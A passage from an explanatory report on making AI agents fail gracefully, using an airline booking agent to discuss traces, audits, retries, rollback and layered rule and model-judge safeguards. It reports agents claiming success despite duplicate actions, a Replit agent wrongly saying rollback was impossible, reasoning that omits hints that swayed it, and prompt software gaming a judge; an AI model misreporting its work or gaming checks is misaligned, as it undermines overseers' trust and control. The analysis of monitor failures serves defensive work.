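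One study tested whether traces can warn of failure during a run, using 660 *τ-bench* runs and showing each method the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the trace. It measured the probability that a method gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, and set 0.70 as the minimum for a useful warning. No method reached 0.70, even with the complete trace. The methods used features such as the number of events and the links between steps, not the text, so a model that read the conversation might do better.

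The results looked better on coding tasks, where one method already scored 0.742 after the first quarter of the run. But failed coding runs tended to be shorter, and a method based on length alone did at least as well. Taking the first quarter of a run also reveals its total length, which a live monitor wouldn't have. If the first quarter is ten steps, the run will last 40.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 45% to 50% of finished traces from Who&When. The two sets of results use different tasks and measures, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that current methods are much more useful for investigating failures than for interrupting them. Once the airline knows about the misread date, it can change the format or add a fixed check that will catch the same problem in time whenever it recurs.

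### Whether logged reasoning explains an action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness can log it, but Pan and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may not have produced the answer.

For Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to that answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of the model's reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, and multiple-choice questions are unlike most agents' work, so the rates may not carry over. But engineers can't rule out an influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

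Logged reasoning is still useful because a model uses its own earlier text as context for later steps. In the airline trace, the sentence identifying R2 as the June trip is good evidence of why the agent then looked up and cancelled R2, but weak evidence of why the model chose R2. Some developers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the log may not contain the original text.

The engineer can test the date-format theory by rerunning the agent from step 3 against a copy of the booking system. Suppose it picks the wrong booking in 8 of 20 runs with the original dates and in none of 20 with the month spelled out. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, so the format is very likely a cause, regardless of how the model explained its choice. A single rerun would prove little, because the agent might have chosen correctly that time even with the original dates. Chen and colleagues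 also reran failed tasks to test suspected causes, which raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, but their method had to generate the suspected causes itself, and an engineer who knows the system may start with better ones.

### Failures that nobody notices

If the passenger hadn't asked for an aisle seat, the trace would have contained no error. The agent would have told her that her June trip was cancelled, and she would have discovered the mistake at the airport in May. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) similarly note that when an agent builds software, the build can finish normally and the program can still have bugs. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, most of the airline agent's failures left a wrong booking and no error message.

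The models in Zhu and Pu's experiment detected almost every failure because each faulty run ended with a check that compared the final record with the correct one. The airline can't build such a check for cancellations, since it has no independent record of which trip the passenger meant. Complaints reveal some of these mistakes, but a passenger who receives too large a refund has little reason to complain.

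A random audit can estimate how many remain. The airline draws a sample of completed actions, whether or not anyone complained, and an auditor compares each one with the customer's request. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n actions is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

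If an auditor finds no errors in 300 actions, the error rate is probably below 1%. For an airline that handles 5,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to 50 mistakes daily. If the auditor finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%. These limits assume that auditors recognize every error they see. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 300 actions gives a limit of about 1.7%.

A sample of all the agent's actions gives little information about rare ones. If 6% of the actions are refunds, a sample of 300 will include about 18 refunds. Finding no errors in those 18 would only show that the error rate for refunds is probably below 15%. The airline should sample refunds separately because mistakes in them cost the most.

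A model judge could read every trace and pass suspicious ones to an auditor. Barke and colleagues paid about $0.05 per trace to have a model diagnose failed runs without AgentRx's extra evidence. At that price, reading all 5,000 traces would cost $250 a day. The airline would still need to audit a random sample of the traces the judge cleared to estimate how many errors it misses.

### Storage, privacy and the law

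Text traces take up little space. The retail runs in AgentRx averaged about 480 characters per step, so a 36-step run comes to roughly 17,000 characters, and 5,000 such runs a day would produce less than 100 megabytes. If the harness saves the whole context, including the policy, at every step, the total could reach about a terabyte a year. Basic cloud storage typically costs two cents per gigabyte per month, or about $20 a month for a terabyte. Monitoring services often charge far more, but for most operators, paying people to read the traces will be the larger expense.

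Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what the harness keeps. The airline's traces would contain names, travel plans and, when passengers cancel because they are ill, medical details. European data-protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Deleting it later can also be difficult. Zhao and colleagues removed free-text descriptions from the public CatchBench data because some contained contact details, but earlier versions are still accessible in the project's online history.

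The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and requires their operators to keep the logs for at least six months. Those duties don't apply yet, and a customer-service agent that cancels bookings probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Companies may have other record-keeping duties under their industry's rules.

Removing all the content from a trace is the simplest way to protect privacy, but Zhu and Pu's results show that it also removes almost any chance of finding the cause. The airline can instead replace each name and card number with a consistent placeholder, so an engineer can still see when two steps refer to the same person. It should leave the travel dates as the agent received them, because an engineer who saw only "[date 1]" and "[date 2]" in the passenger's trace could not tell that the model had misread them.

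## What it means to fail gracefully

When an agent cancels the wrong trip, a trace may show why, but getting the passenger back on her flight depends on how soon somebody notices, what else the agent has done in the meantime, and whether the airline can restore a cancelled seat. Engineers have to plan for recovery before anything goes wrong.

A failure is graceful if somebody notices it in time to act, its effects are limited, and the operator can recover from it. Suppose the agent cancels the May trip by mistake. If an automatic email alerts the passenger that afternoon, no other booking has changed, and the flight still has a free seat, the airline can rebook her in a few minutes. If she finds out at the airport, she misses the trip. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring recoverability by the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it, and how often rollback works.

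Engineers have other goals that sound similar to failing gracefully. Suppose the booking system goes down. An agent that stops safely makes no more changes, while one that continues at reduced function still answers questions about baggage but passes cancellations to staff. If a second booking system takes over and passengers notice nothing, the service hasn't failed at all. Stopping safely isn't always graceful. An agent that halts after sending a refund but before cancelling the trip does no further damage, but unless someone learns that it halted, the passenger keeps both the money and the seat.

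### Faults, errors and failures

The usual definitions of fault, error and failure come from a 2004 paper by Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr. Recent work on agents for cloud operations, such as *SREGym* (2026), still cites it. An error is a wrong state inside the system, and a fault is its cause, such as a bug. A failure occurs when the service that users receive is wrong.

In the wrong cancellation, the ambiguous date format is a fault. It leads to errors, first in the model's text and then in the database, which lists the May trip as cancelled. For the passenger, the failure comes when the airline turns her away at the airport. The time between the error and the failure is the time available for repair. There may be weeks to restore the May trip, but the PocketOS deletion left almost no time for repair.

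In their VentureBeat article, Kumar and Singh sort failures by who notices them. In a recoverable error, the agent sees that an action didn't work and tries something else. Monitoring catches a detectable failure before it does much damage. Nobody notices an undetectable failure until much later, for example when an agent has misread requests for weeks. Such a failure can't be graceful, even if each mistake would have been easy to reverse. Recovering from an error also requires the agent to know whether its action worked, which it doesn't always.

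### When a call times out

A timeout is a limit on how long the harness waits for a tool to answer. It ends the waiting, but not necessarily the request. Suppose the agent has refunded $420 and now calls `cancel_reservation`. After 30 seconds without an answer, the harness gives the agent a timeout error. Any of the following may have happened:

- The request never reached the booking system, so the trip still stands.
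- The booking system cancelled the trip, but the network lost its reply.
- The request is waiting in a queue and will take effect later.

The agent receives the same error message in each case. Cancelling the booking again does no harm because cancellation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. But the agent might restart the whole procedure and send another $420.

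An idempotency key prevents the second payment. The key is a label, such as "booking R2, cancellation refund", that the harness attaches to the refund request. The payment software keeps a list of the labels it has handled, and if a request arrives with one of them, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The label has to identify the intended effect. If the harness makes a new label for each attempt, the software will pay twice. If it builds the label only from the booking number and the amount, the software may block a second $50 voucher meant for another passenger on the same booking.

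A queued request can cause trouble even if the agent never retries. Suppose the agent looks up the booking, finds it still active, tells the passenger she has her seat, and arranges to take back the refund. A minute later the delayed cancellation goes through, and she has neither the seat nor the money. The agent should instead tell her the outcome is unknown and keep the case open until the booking system confirms what happened.

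Changing the order of the steps also helps. If the agent cancels first and waits for confirmation before it refunds, a timeout on the cancellation can't leave a passenger with both the money and the seat. The harness can then repeat the refund with the same key until it succeeds.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions after such faults. Li tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email and similar work, and instructed them to do everything exactly once. The table gives the results for the six leading models.

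| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress when the timeout arrived | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice and reported success | 74% |

The leading models usually checked whether an action had taken effect before they repeated it. This works when only the reply is missing, but if the request is still on its way, the check finds nothing and the agent may repeat the action. Across all the models, the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so the operator can't rely on the agent to notice the duplicate.

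Li also proves that checking before retrying can't always prevent duplicates. Two cases can look identical to the agent: in one, the network has lost the request, and in the other, the request will take effect in ten minutes. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must eventually send the request again, say after five minutes. In the second case it sees the same things for those five minutes, so it also sends the request again, and both requests take effect.

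Waiting longer solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys on every action and software to attach them, 94% of runs gave the right result and the average run took 1.5 minutes. The duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from two cases in which the agent changed the key when it retried. Agents that reused the original key produced none, so it is safer for the harness to choose the keys.

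Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from keys in *UndoBench*. Two commercial models completed about 79% of attempts at 12 test workflows when nothing went wrong. When a reply got lost and the agent's set-up just repeated failed calls, the models recovered in only 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Sending keys raised this only to 33%, because just three of the services used them to block repeats. When every service did so, recovery reached 97%. An airline therefore gains little from keys if its payment provider ignores them.

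Recovery after a lost reply was much worse in this experiment than in Li's, probably because the basic retry rule repeated a call after any error, while Li's models could check first. Li found that automatic retries in the software around the model lowered the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. Many programs retry this way by default, so engineers should turn off automatic retries for any action that isn't safe to repeat.

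### Limits on repetition

Retrying is the right response to many brief faults. If each call fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, three retries reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000. But during an outage, all four attempts will fail. A harness therefore needs a limit on retries, and it usually waits longer before each one, for example one second, then two, then four.

Kumar and Singh describe an agent that had no limit on its attempts to resolve a scheduling conflict. Whenever people rejected a time, it proposed another, and it sent 300 calendar invitations in an hour. Kumar and Singh say that with a proper limit, the agent would have handed the problem to a person after the fifth attempt.

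A limit on failed calls might not have helped, because each call to the calendar software succeeded. The invitations presumably proposed different times, so a test for identical calls could have missed them too. A rate limit caps the number of actions of one type in a given period, whether or not they are repeats. With a cap of 20 invitations an hour, the agent would have stopped after 20, which is still too many but much less disruptive than 300.

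Kumar and Singh also want agents to have circuit breakers, though they don't explain how these work. In software, a circuit breaker counts recent failures across many requests. After five failures in a minute, for example, the harness might refuse all calls to the booking system for the next minute, then allow one trial call and resume the rest if it succeeds. This protects a failing system from the combined calls of all conversations, whereas a retry limit applies to each conversation separately. If 200 conversations are in progress when the booking system slows down and each retries three times, the system receives 800 calls instead of 200.

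An action budget limits the total effect of an agent whose individual actions all look normal. With the action weights in Kumar and Singh's scheme, a daily budget of 10,000 units would cover ten vendor payments or 1,000 emails, and a person would have to approve anything more. But legitimate demand varies. If a storm grounds 100 flights, an airline's agent may use up its refund budget by mid-morning and leave staff to handle the remaining refunds on their busiest day. The airline should decide in advance who can raise the budget and what they must check first.

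### Dry runs and staged autonomy

A dry run simulates an action without carrying it out. Before an agent cancels a trip, the booking software might report that the call would cancel two flights, refund $420 and release the last seat in that cabin. The last detail is especially useful because it means the airline may not be able to undo the cancellation. But a dry run doesn't check whether the passenger meant this trip, and the situation may change before the real call.

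Staged autonomy limits the harm an agent can do while its operator is still learning how it behaves. Kumar and Singh start new agents with read-only access, then allow low-risk changes such as creating calendar events. High-risk actions still need a person's approval or remain off limits. Before an agent goes live, they run it in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions without acting on them, and compare its choices with those of the staff doing the work.

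For an airline, shadow mode would be a good test of whether the agent chooses the right refunds but a poor test of recovery, because an agent that never sends a payment never has to deal with one that times out. The airline would have to inject such faults in a test system. It also makes sense to repeat the stages when the model changes and to promote the agent separately for each kind of action, since a good record on seat changes is weak evidence that it will handle refunds well.

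### Rollback and compensation

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback returns the system to it. This works well when the agent is the only one making changes, as in a private copy of a program's files. Even then, the decision to roll back shouldn't depend on the agent's advice. In the Replit deletion, rollback restored the data after the agent had said this was impossible.

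Rollback works badly on shared systems. If an airline restored its booking database to undo one cancellation from an hour ago, it would also erase every booking other customers had made since. It needs a compensating action instead, a new action that counteracts the old one, such as rebooking the passenger on the same flight. Compensation may be incomplete, because someone else may have bought the seat.

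In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a general method of dividing a long job into steps and giving each one a compensating step. If a step fails, software runs the compensating steps for the steps already completed, usually in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to apply compensation to agents.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the agent can release the car and cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't recall the email. The system therefore treats actions differently depending on whether software can undo them. It makes reservations immediately and cancels them if the job fails, but holds the email until the whole job is ready to finish.

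Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on a retail agent by injecting faults into 30% of its tool calls. The agent completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with their system and two or fewer with most of the alternatives. But it completed 16 with a simpler method that resumed from checkpoints, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate system for recovery alone.

### The Transactional No-Regression method

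Pan and colleagues recommend a method that Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, developed for agents that repair cloud services. Its aim is that a failed repair should never leave the service worse off than before. Chen and colleagues first define the severity of a system state s:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair then goes through these steps:

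1. The system records its current state and lets only one agent make changes.
2. The agent carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. The system measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so the system keeps the changes. In another, it rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. Every plan ends at or below its starting severity, so the severity between plans can't exceed its original level, however many plans the agent tries.

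The guarantee depends on two assumptions. One is that undoing a plan restores the earlier state exactly. To make this more likely, the system refuses actions it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that undoing an action perfectly is still difficult when it affects an application's own data or an outside service.

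The other assumption is that the severity score captures the harm that matters. A plan that corrupts customer records without setting off an alert would pass. The guarantee also applies only between plans, so customers may still experience the rise from 12 to 18 while a repair is in progress.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o:

| Method | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
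|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retry without undoing the last attempt | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying alone solved only one more problem, probably because each failed repair left behind changes that got in the way of the next one. This is good evidence for undoing a failed attempt before trying again, though 13 problems are few and the model is old. Results from a second benchmark are less convincing. The agent solved 9 of 18 problems there, but in eight it took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected components, whereas many real faults would have come back.

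Several companies report using agents for cloud operations in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, warns that each report comes from the company that built the agent and that the results were not measured on a common benchmark. The measured benefits of undo therefore come mostly from laboratory tests.

### Payments and emails that nobody can recall

Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which a job failed and its email should not have been sent. With no protection, all 500 emails went out. Compensation alone, where the software undoes a failed job's earlier actions, let 400 through because they had been sent before the undoing started. Holding emails until the end of the job stopped all 500, and it didn't block any of the 500 valid emails in a matching test. This result depends on engineers labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately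 mislabelled the email tool as reversible, 300 invalid emails went out.

Holding an action helps only if a problem comes to light before the action is released. When the agent cancels the wrong trip, every step succeeds, so the confirmation email goes out as usual. The email is useful here because it may alert the passenger to the mistake. An airline could also delay refund payments for an hour to give her time to object before the money moves.

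A job with two irreversible actions is harder still. If the agent must send a bank transfer and an email, it has to send one first, and the other may then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software outside the two services can't release both as a single action. Their system retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what was sent. The failure can still be noticed and limited, but full recovery may depend on the recipient agreeing to return the money.

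### When stopping is the harm

Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but it can be the worst one in the middle of a database migration, a change to how a database organizes its records. Suppose an agent is splitting each passenger's name in an airline's database into separate fields for first name and surname. If the agent stops halfway, neither the old booking software nor the new can read all the records. Check-in may fail until somebody finishes the change or reverses it.

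Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step jobs partway through, including a database migration. Repeating the failed call never led to recovery, and neither did attaching idempotency keys to individual calls. These keys can prevent a step from happening twice, but they don't show which steps of an unfinished job remain. Checking the current state before retrying rescued a cloud deployment every time but never rescued the other three jobs. The interrupted migration left a partly created table that didn't match the database's catalogue. The agents had no special repair tools, so the results may understate what a well-prepared operator could do.

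It is better to design the job so that every stopping point is safe. Some databases can treat a whole migration as one transaction, so an interruption leaves the old structure intact. Otherwise, the airline can add the new name fields beside the old ones, copy the data across, switch the software over, and delete the old fields only after everything has worked for a while. An agent can stop between any two stages without breaking check-in.

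Safety limits have to allow for jobs that should not be left half done. If the budget runs out after 60 of 100 steps, the agent stops with the job neither finished nor undone. Before the job starts, the harness should confirm that enough budget remains to finish or undo it.

### The cost of abstaining

An agent can avoid many failures by handing difficult requests to a person. Pan and colleagues count a justified handover as a success. Scoring every handover as a failure would reward guessing. But an agent that hands over every request is useless, even though it never makes errors like cancelling the wrong trip.

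Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests and gets 100 wrong if it acts on them all. A more cautious version hands over 400, including 80 of the ones it would have got wrong. Of the 600 it handles itself, it gets 580 right and 20 wrong. If every handover counts as a success, the cautious version scores 98%, and an agent that hands over every request scores 100%. If only the 80 handovers that prevented a mistake count, the cautious version scores 66%, below the 90% scored by the version that always acts.

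The airline can't choose between the versions from either score alone, because the better choice depends on how much a mistake costs. If staff handle each request correctly for $5 and a mistake costs $200, the cautious version costs $6,000 in handovers and mistakes, and the other costs $20,000. If a mistake costs $10, the totals are $2,200 and $1,000. An operator should therefore report correct actions, wrong actions and handovers separately for each type of request. To estimate how many handovers were necessary, it can record what the agent would have done and compare that with what the staff member decided.

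Li's experiment gives some evidence that asking for help prevents harm. When a service offered no way to check whether an action had worked, the leading models asked a human operator in 87% of the faulty cases and duplicated 13% of the actions. When a reliable check was available, they mostly used it instead and duplicated 28%, because the check couldn't detect requests still in progress. But Li's simulated operator could look up what had really happened to any failed request and normally replied in 15 minutes. A real operator might take longer, and a passenger whose flight leaves in an hour could miss her chance to cancel while she waits.

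## Whether the layers' protection adds up

An airline's agent may have several layers that could each stop a bad action, such as a fixed check, a second language model that reviews each proposed action, and a member of staff. People add layers hoping each will catch what the others miss. How much safer the layers make the agent depends on whether they miss the same bad actions.

### The multiplication argument

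A layer's miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and the joint miss rate is the share that every layer lets through. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

joint miss rate = p₁ × P(layer 2 misses, given that layer 1 missed)

If the layers err independently, a miss by layer 1 doesn't change the chance of a miss by layer 2. The last term is then p₂, and the miss rates multiply. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss 0.1%, so an airline could get excellent protection from three mediocre checks. But if all three miss the same actions, the joint miss rate is still 10%, and two of the layers add no protection.

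The argument applies only to layers that could each stop the same bad action. A check on who owns a booking and a check for flown flights enforce different rules, so neither makes up for the other's mistakes. Logging can't stop an action. A better prompt reduces the number of bad proposals, but it probably removes the obvious ones first. The bad proposals that reach the later layers are then harder to catch, on average, than those in the airline's tests, so the layers' miss rates may rise.

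### Why layers fail together

In engineering, a common cause is a single event that defeats several safeguards. When the agent cancelled the May trip instead of the June one, the common cause was the ambiguous date, which appeared both in the lookup and on the passenger's confirmation screen. The agent might well have stated high confidence, since it had no sign that the date could be read another way. A second model reading the same lookup could easily have made the same mistake.

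Similar training is another common cause. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can have the same blind spots even if they share no code.

Layers can also fail together just because some cases are hard. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic experiment on this in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. At the time, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write programs from one specification without working together, then ran all the programs on the same inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because different students had trouble with the same parts of the problem.

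A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown mathematically why this happens. Let d be the chance that a layer misses a particular action. If two separately built layers find the same actions hard, then

joint miss rate = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The variance can't be negative, so any variation in difficulty raises the joint miss rate above the simple product. Suppose each of two layers misses 1% of easy bad actions and 50% of hard ones, and one bad action in ten is hard. Each layer's overall miss rate is 5.9%, so multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.35%. The actual rate is 2.5%, about seven times as high.

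Engineers who design safety equipment often allow for common causes with a number called the beta factor. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backup. If two similar components each fail with probability p, then approximately

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that makes both fail. Both layers then fail together 1.8% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent. If each layer fails only 1% of the time and the shared fraction is still a tenth, both fail together 0.108% of the time, nearly eleven times the 0.01% expected under independence. Common causes therefore raise the joint failure rate by a larger factor as the individual layers get better.

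### Model judges and who has the last word

A model judge, such as the one in *AgentPolicyForge*, can check requirements that code can't express. It returns a verdict, such as approve, reject or refer to a person, and ordinary code applies that verdict. But the judge is also a language model, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as the agent.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways that automated scoring went wrong in software that improves prompts without human help. In this software, one model rewrites a prompt, tests score the new version, often using a model judge, and the software keeps changes that raise the score. One judge gave a code library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. Another marked an agent wrong for flagging an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon.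 In another case, the software learned to fill an agent's explanations with phrases the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

Rewriting a judge's instructions didn't help much. Across five versions of its instructions, one judge matched the reference scores exactly on 23 to 25 of 54 code repositories. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the number to 28. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than advising it, but a gain of three repositories over the original version could be due to chance, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

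Wahi's main recommendation is that "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse". A change goes ahead only if the fixed checks and the judge both accept it. Wahi applies this rule to changes in prompts, but it suits an agent's actions too. Suppose a fixed check and a judge each independently miss 10% of bad actions. If both must approve an action, 1% of bad actions get through. If the judge can overturn the check's rejections, 10% get through, because every bad action the judge wrongly approves goes ahead.

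The evidence for the rule is weaker than the argument for it. The fixed checks logged 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds of changes, but Wahi didn't run the same rounds without the checks. Six of the 13 reversed changes that had lowered the pass rate, and a model judge decides what passes in some of the test sets, so a fixed threshold there still depends on the judge. The 13 also include a corrupted prompt that, by Wahi's own account, the software had accepted and only a human audit caught.

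Faulty checks, such as Reddy and colleagues' check on baggage, also do more harm under this rule, because a sensible judge can't overrule them. An airline that follows Wahi's rule needs a quick way for a person to correct a check or approve an exception.

### How often rules and judges miss the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether these layers fail independently. Yang tested five layers on 1,119 written examples of agent actions, each labeled with the right response: block for 560, allow for 379, and only warn for 180.

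One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules, each looking for a pattern in the text of the proposed action. The other four were model judges: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. All five layers could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. The judges didn't see the actions' written descriptions, because many of them gave away the right answer.

Used alone, the rules missed 13.4% of the 560 bad actions, and the Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5%. For two pairs of these layers, the table compares the actual miss rate with the rate predicted by multiplying the individual rates.

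| Pair | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% (about 6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Multiplying miss rates predicted the combined miss rate well for the rules and a judge, but badly for the two judges. Opus missed about 9% of the actions that the rules had missed, which is roughly its usual rate, but 49% of those that Haiku had missed. For the two judges, the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.46, meaning that nearly half of each judge's misses behave as if they had a common cause.

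In all six pairs of judges, the two judges missed the same actions significantly more often than chance would explain. This was not true of any of the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang turns these results into a measure called multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the stack's typical miss rate:

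n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the rules and Opus, g is 11.9% and n is 2.06, because the joint miss rate of 0.0125 is about 0.119 to the power 2.06. These two layers protect about as well as two independent ones. For Haiku and Opus, n is 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of the protection an independent layer would.

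When the layers' misses overlap as much as possible, n is 1 if their miss rates are equal and higher if they differ. A stack that combines a weak layer with a strong one can therefore have a fairly high n even if the layers are not at all independent. Yang reports this minimum n beside each result. It was between 1.01 and 1.17 for the two-layer stacks in the next table.

The earlier figures treat a referral to a person as a catch. Yang also uses a stricter count, in which a referral is a miss because the layer itself didn't stop the action. The stricter count gives these results:

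| Stack | Actual layers | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 2 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and one judge | 2 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Four judges | 4 | 1.65 |
| Rules and four judges | 5 | 2.77 |

The last value is very uncertain because it rests on only two joint misses. Still, the rules combined with any one judge caught more bad actions than all four judges together. The four judges all missed the same 19 of the 560 bad actions, and adding the rules reduced this to two.

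Using judges from different companies doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions. On the stricter count, the DeepSeek judge and any one of the other judges were together worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude models. The DeepSeek judge and the rules were together worth 1.83.

A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to what it adds. Yang gave the rules an extra pack for cloud computing, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of bad actions by itself, caught a few that such groups had missed. An airline choosing a new layer should therefore test it on the actions that its existing layers let through.

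### How far the results reach

The results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Before collecting the new judges' verdicts, Yang set a standard for independence: a judge's odds of missing an action should differ by less than a factor of two between actions the rules missed and actions they caught. None of the four pairs met the standard, mostly because there were too few joint misses to tell. The rules and Opus had only seven joint misses, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The upper end is nearly twice the rate predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. The safest reading is that any overlap between the misses of rules and judges is much smaller than the overlap between judges.

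The test also favored the rules, because Yang's project team had used 300 of the actions to tune them. While writing another 630, the team added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The rules missed only about 6% of the bad actions in these two sets, but 52.9% in the remaining set, which covered unfamiliar work such as administering cloud systems. Even if the two layers fail independently, rules that miss this many bad actions will let through about half of those the other layer misses.

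Yang also tried the rules and the three Claude judges on risky shell commands that another research team had collected. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. When the rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, probably because so many of the commands were hard for every layer. Multiplying miss rates may therefore work least well on actions unlike those an airline's engineers had in mind, which is where the airline needs it most.

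The experiment measured a joint miss rate of 1.3% on a fixed list of actions, with no attacker involved. An attacker who could study the layers would look for actions that all of them miss, so this rate gives no bound on how often such an attacker would succeed.

The experiment also can't show why judges miss the same actions. Yang estimates that between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses come from hard cases, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts referrals. The rest could come from similar training or from difficulty that the measure didn't detect.

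The split between rules and judges appeared again when the test was repeated with different Claude versions, but the judges' miss rates changed a lot. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 bad actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But Sonnet 4.6 also blocked or otherwise flagged 76 of the 379 good actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. An earlier collection, also recorded as using Sonnet 4.6, had only 6 such false alarms, so the way Yang presented the task may have mattered as much as the model. An airline can't assume that a judge will have the same error rates it had in someone else's test.

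How much guards protect an agent also depends on its model. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the same set of guards made attacks less successful against one model and more successful against another, though the largest effects it reports come from a single experimental setting.

To measure its own stack, an airline would have to run every layer on every test action, even after one layer has blocked the action. Live records usually can't replace this test, because there is no reason to run the judge once the rules have rejected an action. The airline would also need to test about 300 bad actions, with each caught by at least one layer, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% get past all the layers.

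### When a referral counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 bad actions to a person, far more than any other layer did. It missed only 1.4% of bad actions if every referral counts as a catch, which makes it easily the most accurate judge, but an ordinary 9.8% if referrals count as misses.

Whether referrals count as catches also changes which layer looks worth adding for an operator who already has the three Claude judges. If referrals count, the three judges together missed 26 bad actions, of which GPT-5.5 would catch 21 and the rules 22, so the two seem about equally useful. If they don't, the judges missed 32, of which GPT-5.5 would catch 13 and the rules 28.

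Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting rule, though some did not fully reverse. Counting referrals as catches always favoured the judge that referred more cases. In one comparison, the apparent benefit of using judges from different companies shrank by half. A company comparing judges could easily buy the wrong one if it didn't know how the supplier had counted referrals.

The right way to count referrals depends on what share of bad actions the human reviewers stop, and Yang had no data on those reviewers. If they stop 60% of the bad actions they see, which is roughly the better of the two catch rates from the studies of human approval, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be 4.8%. If they stop only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, it would be 8.7%. Reviewers may also do worse on these cases than on average, since the judge refers the cases that are hard for it to classify.

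### What extra layers cost

A bad action gets through only if every layer misses it, but a single layer can stop a good one. Suppose three layers each wrongly block 5% of good actions, independently. The share of good actions that at least one layer stops is

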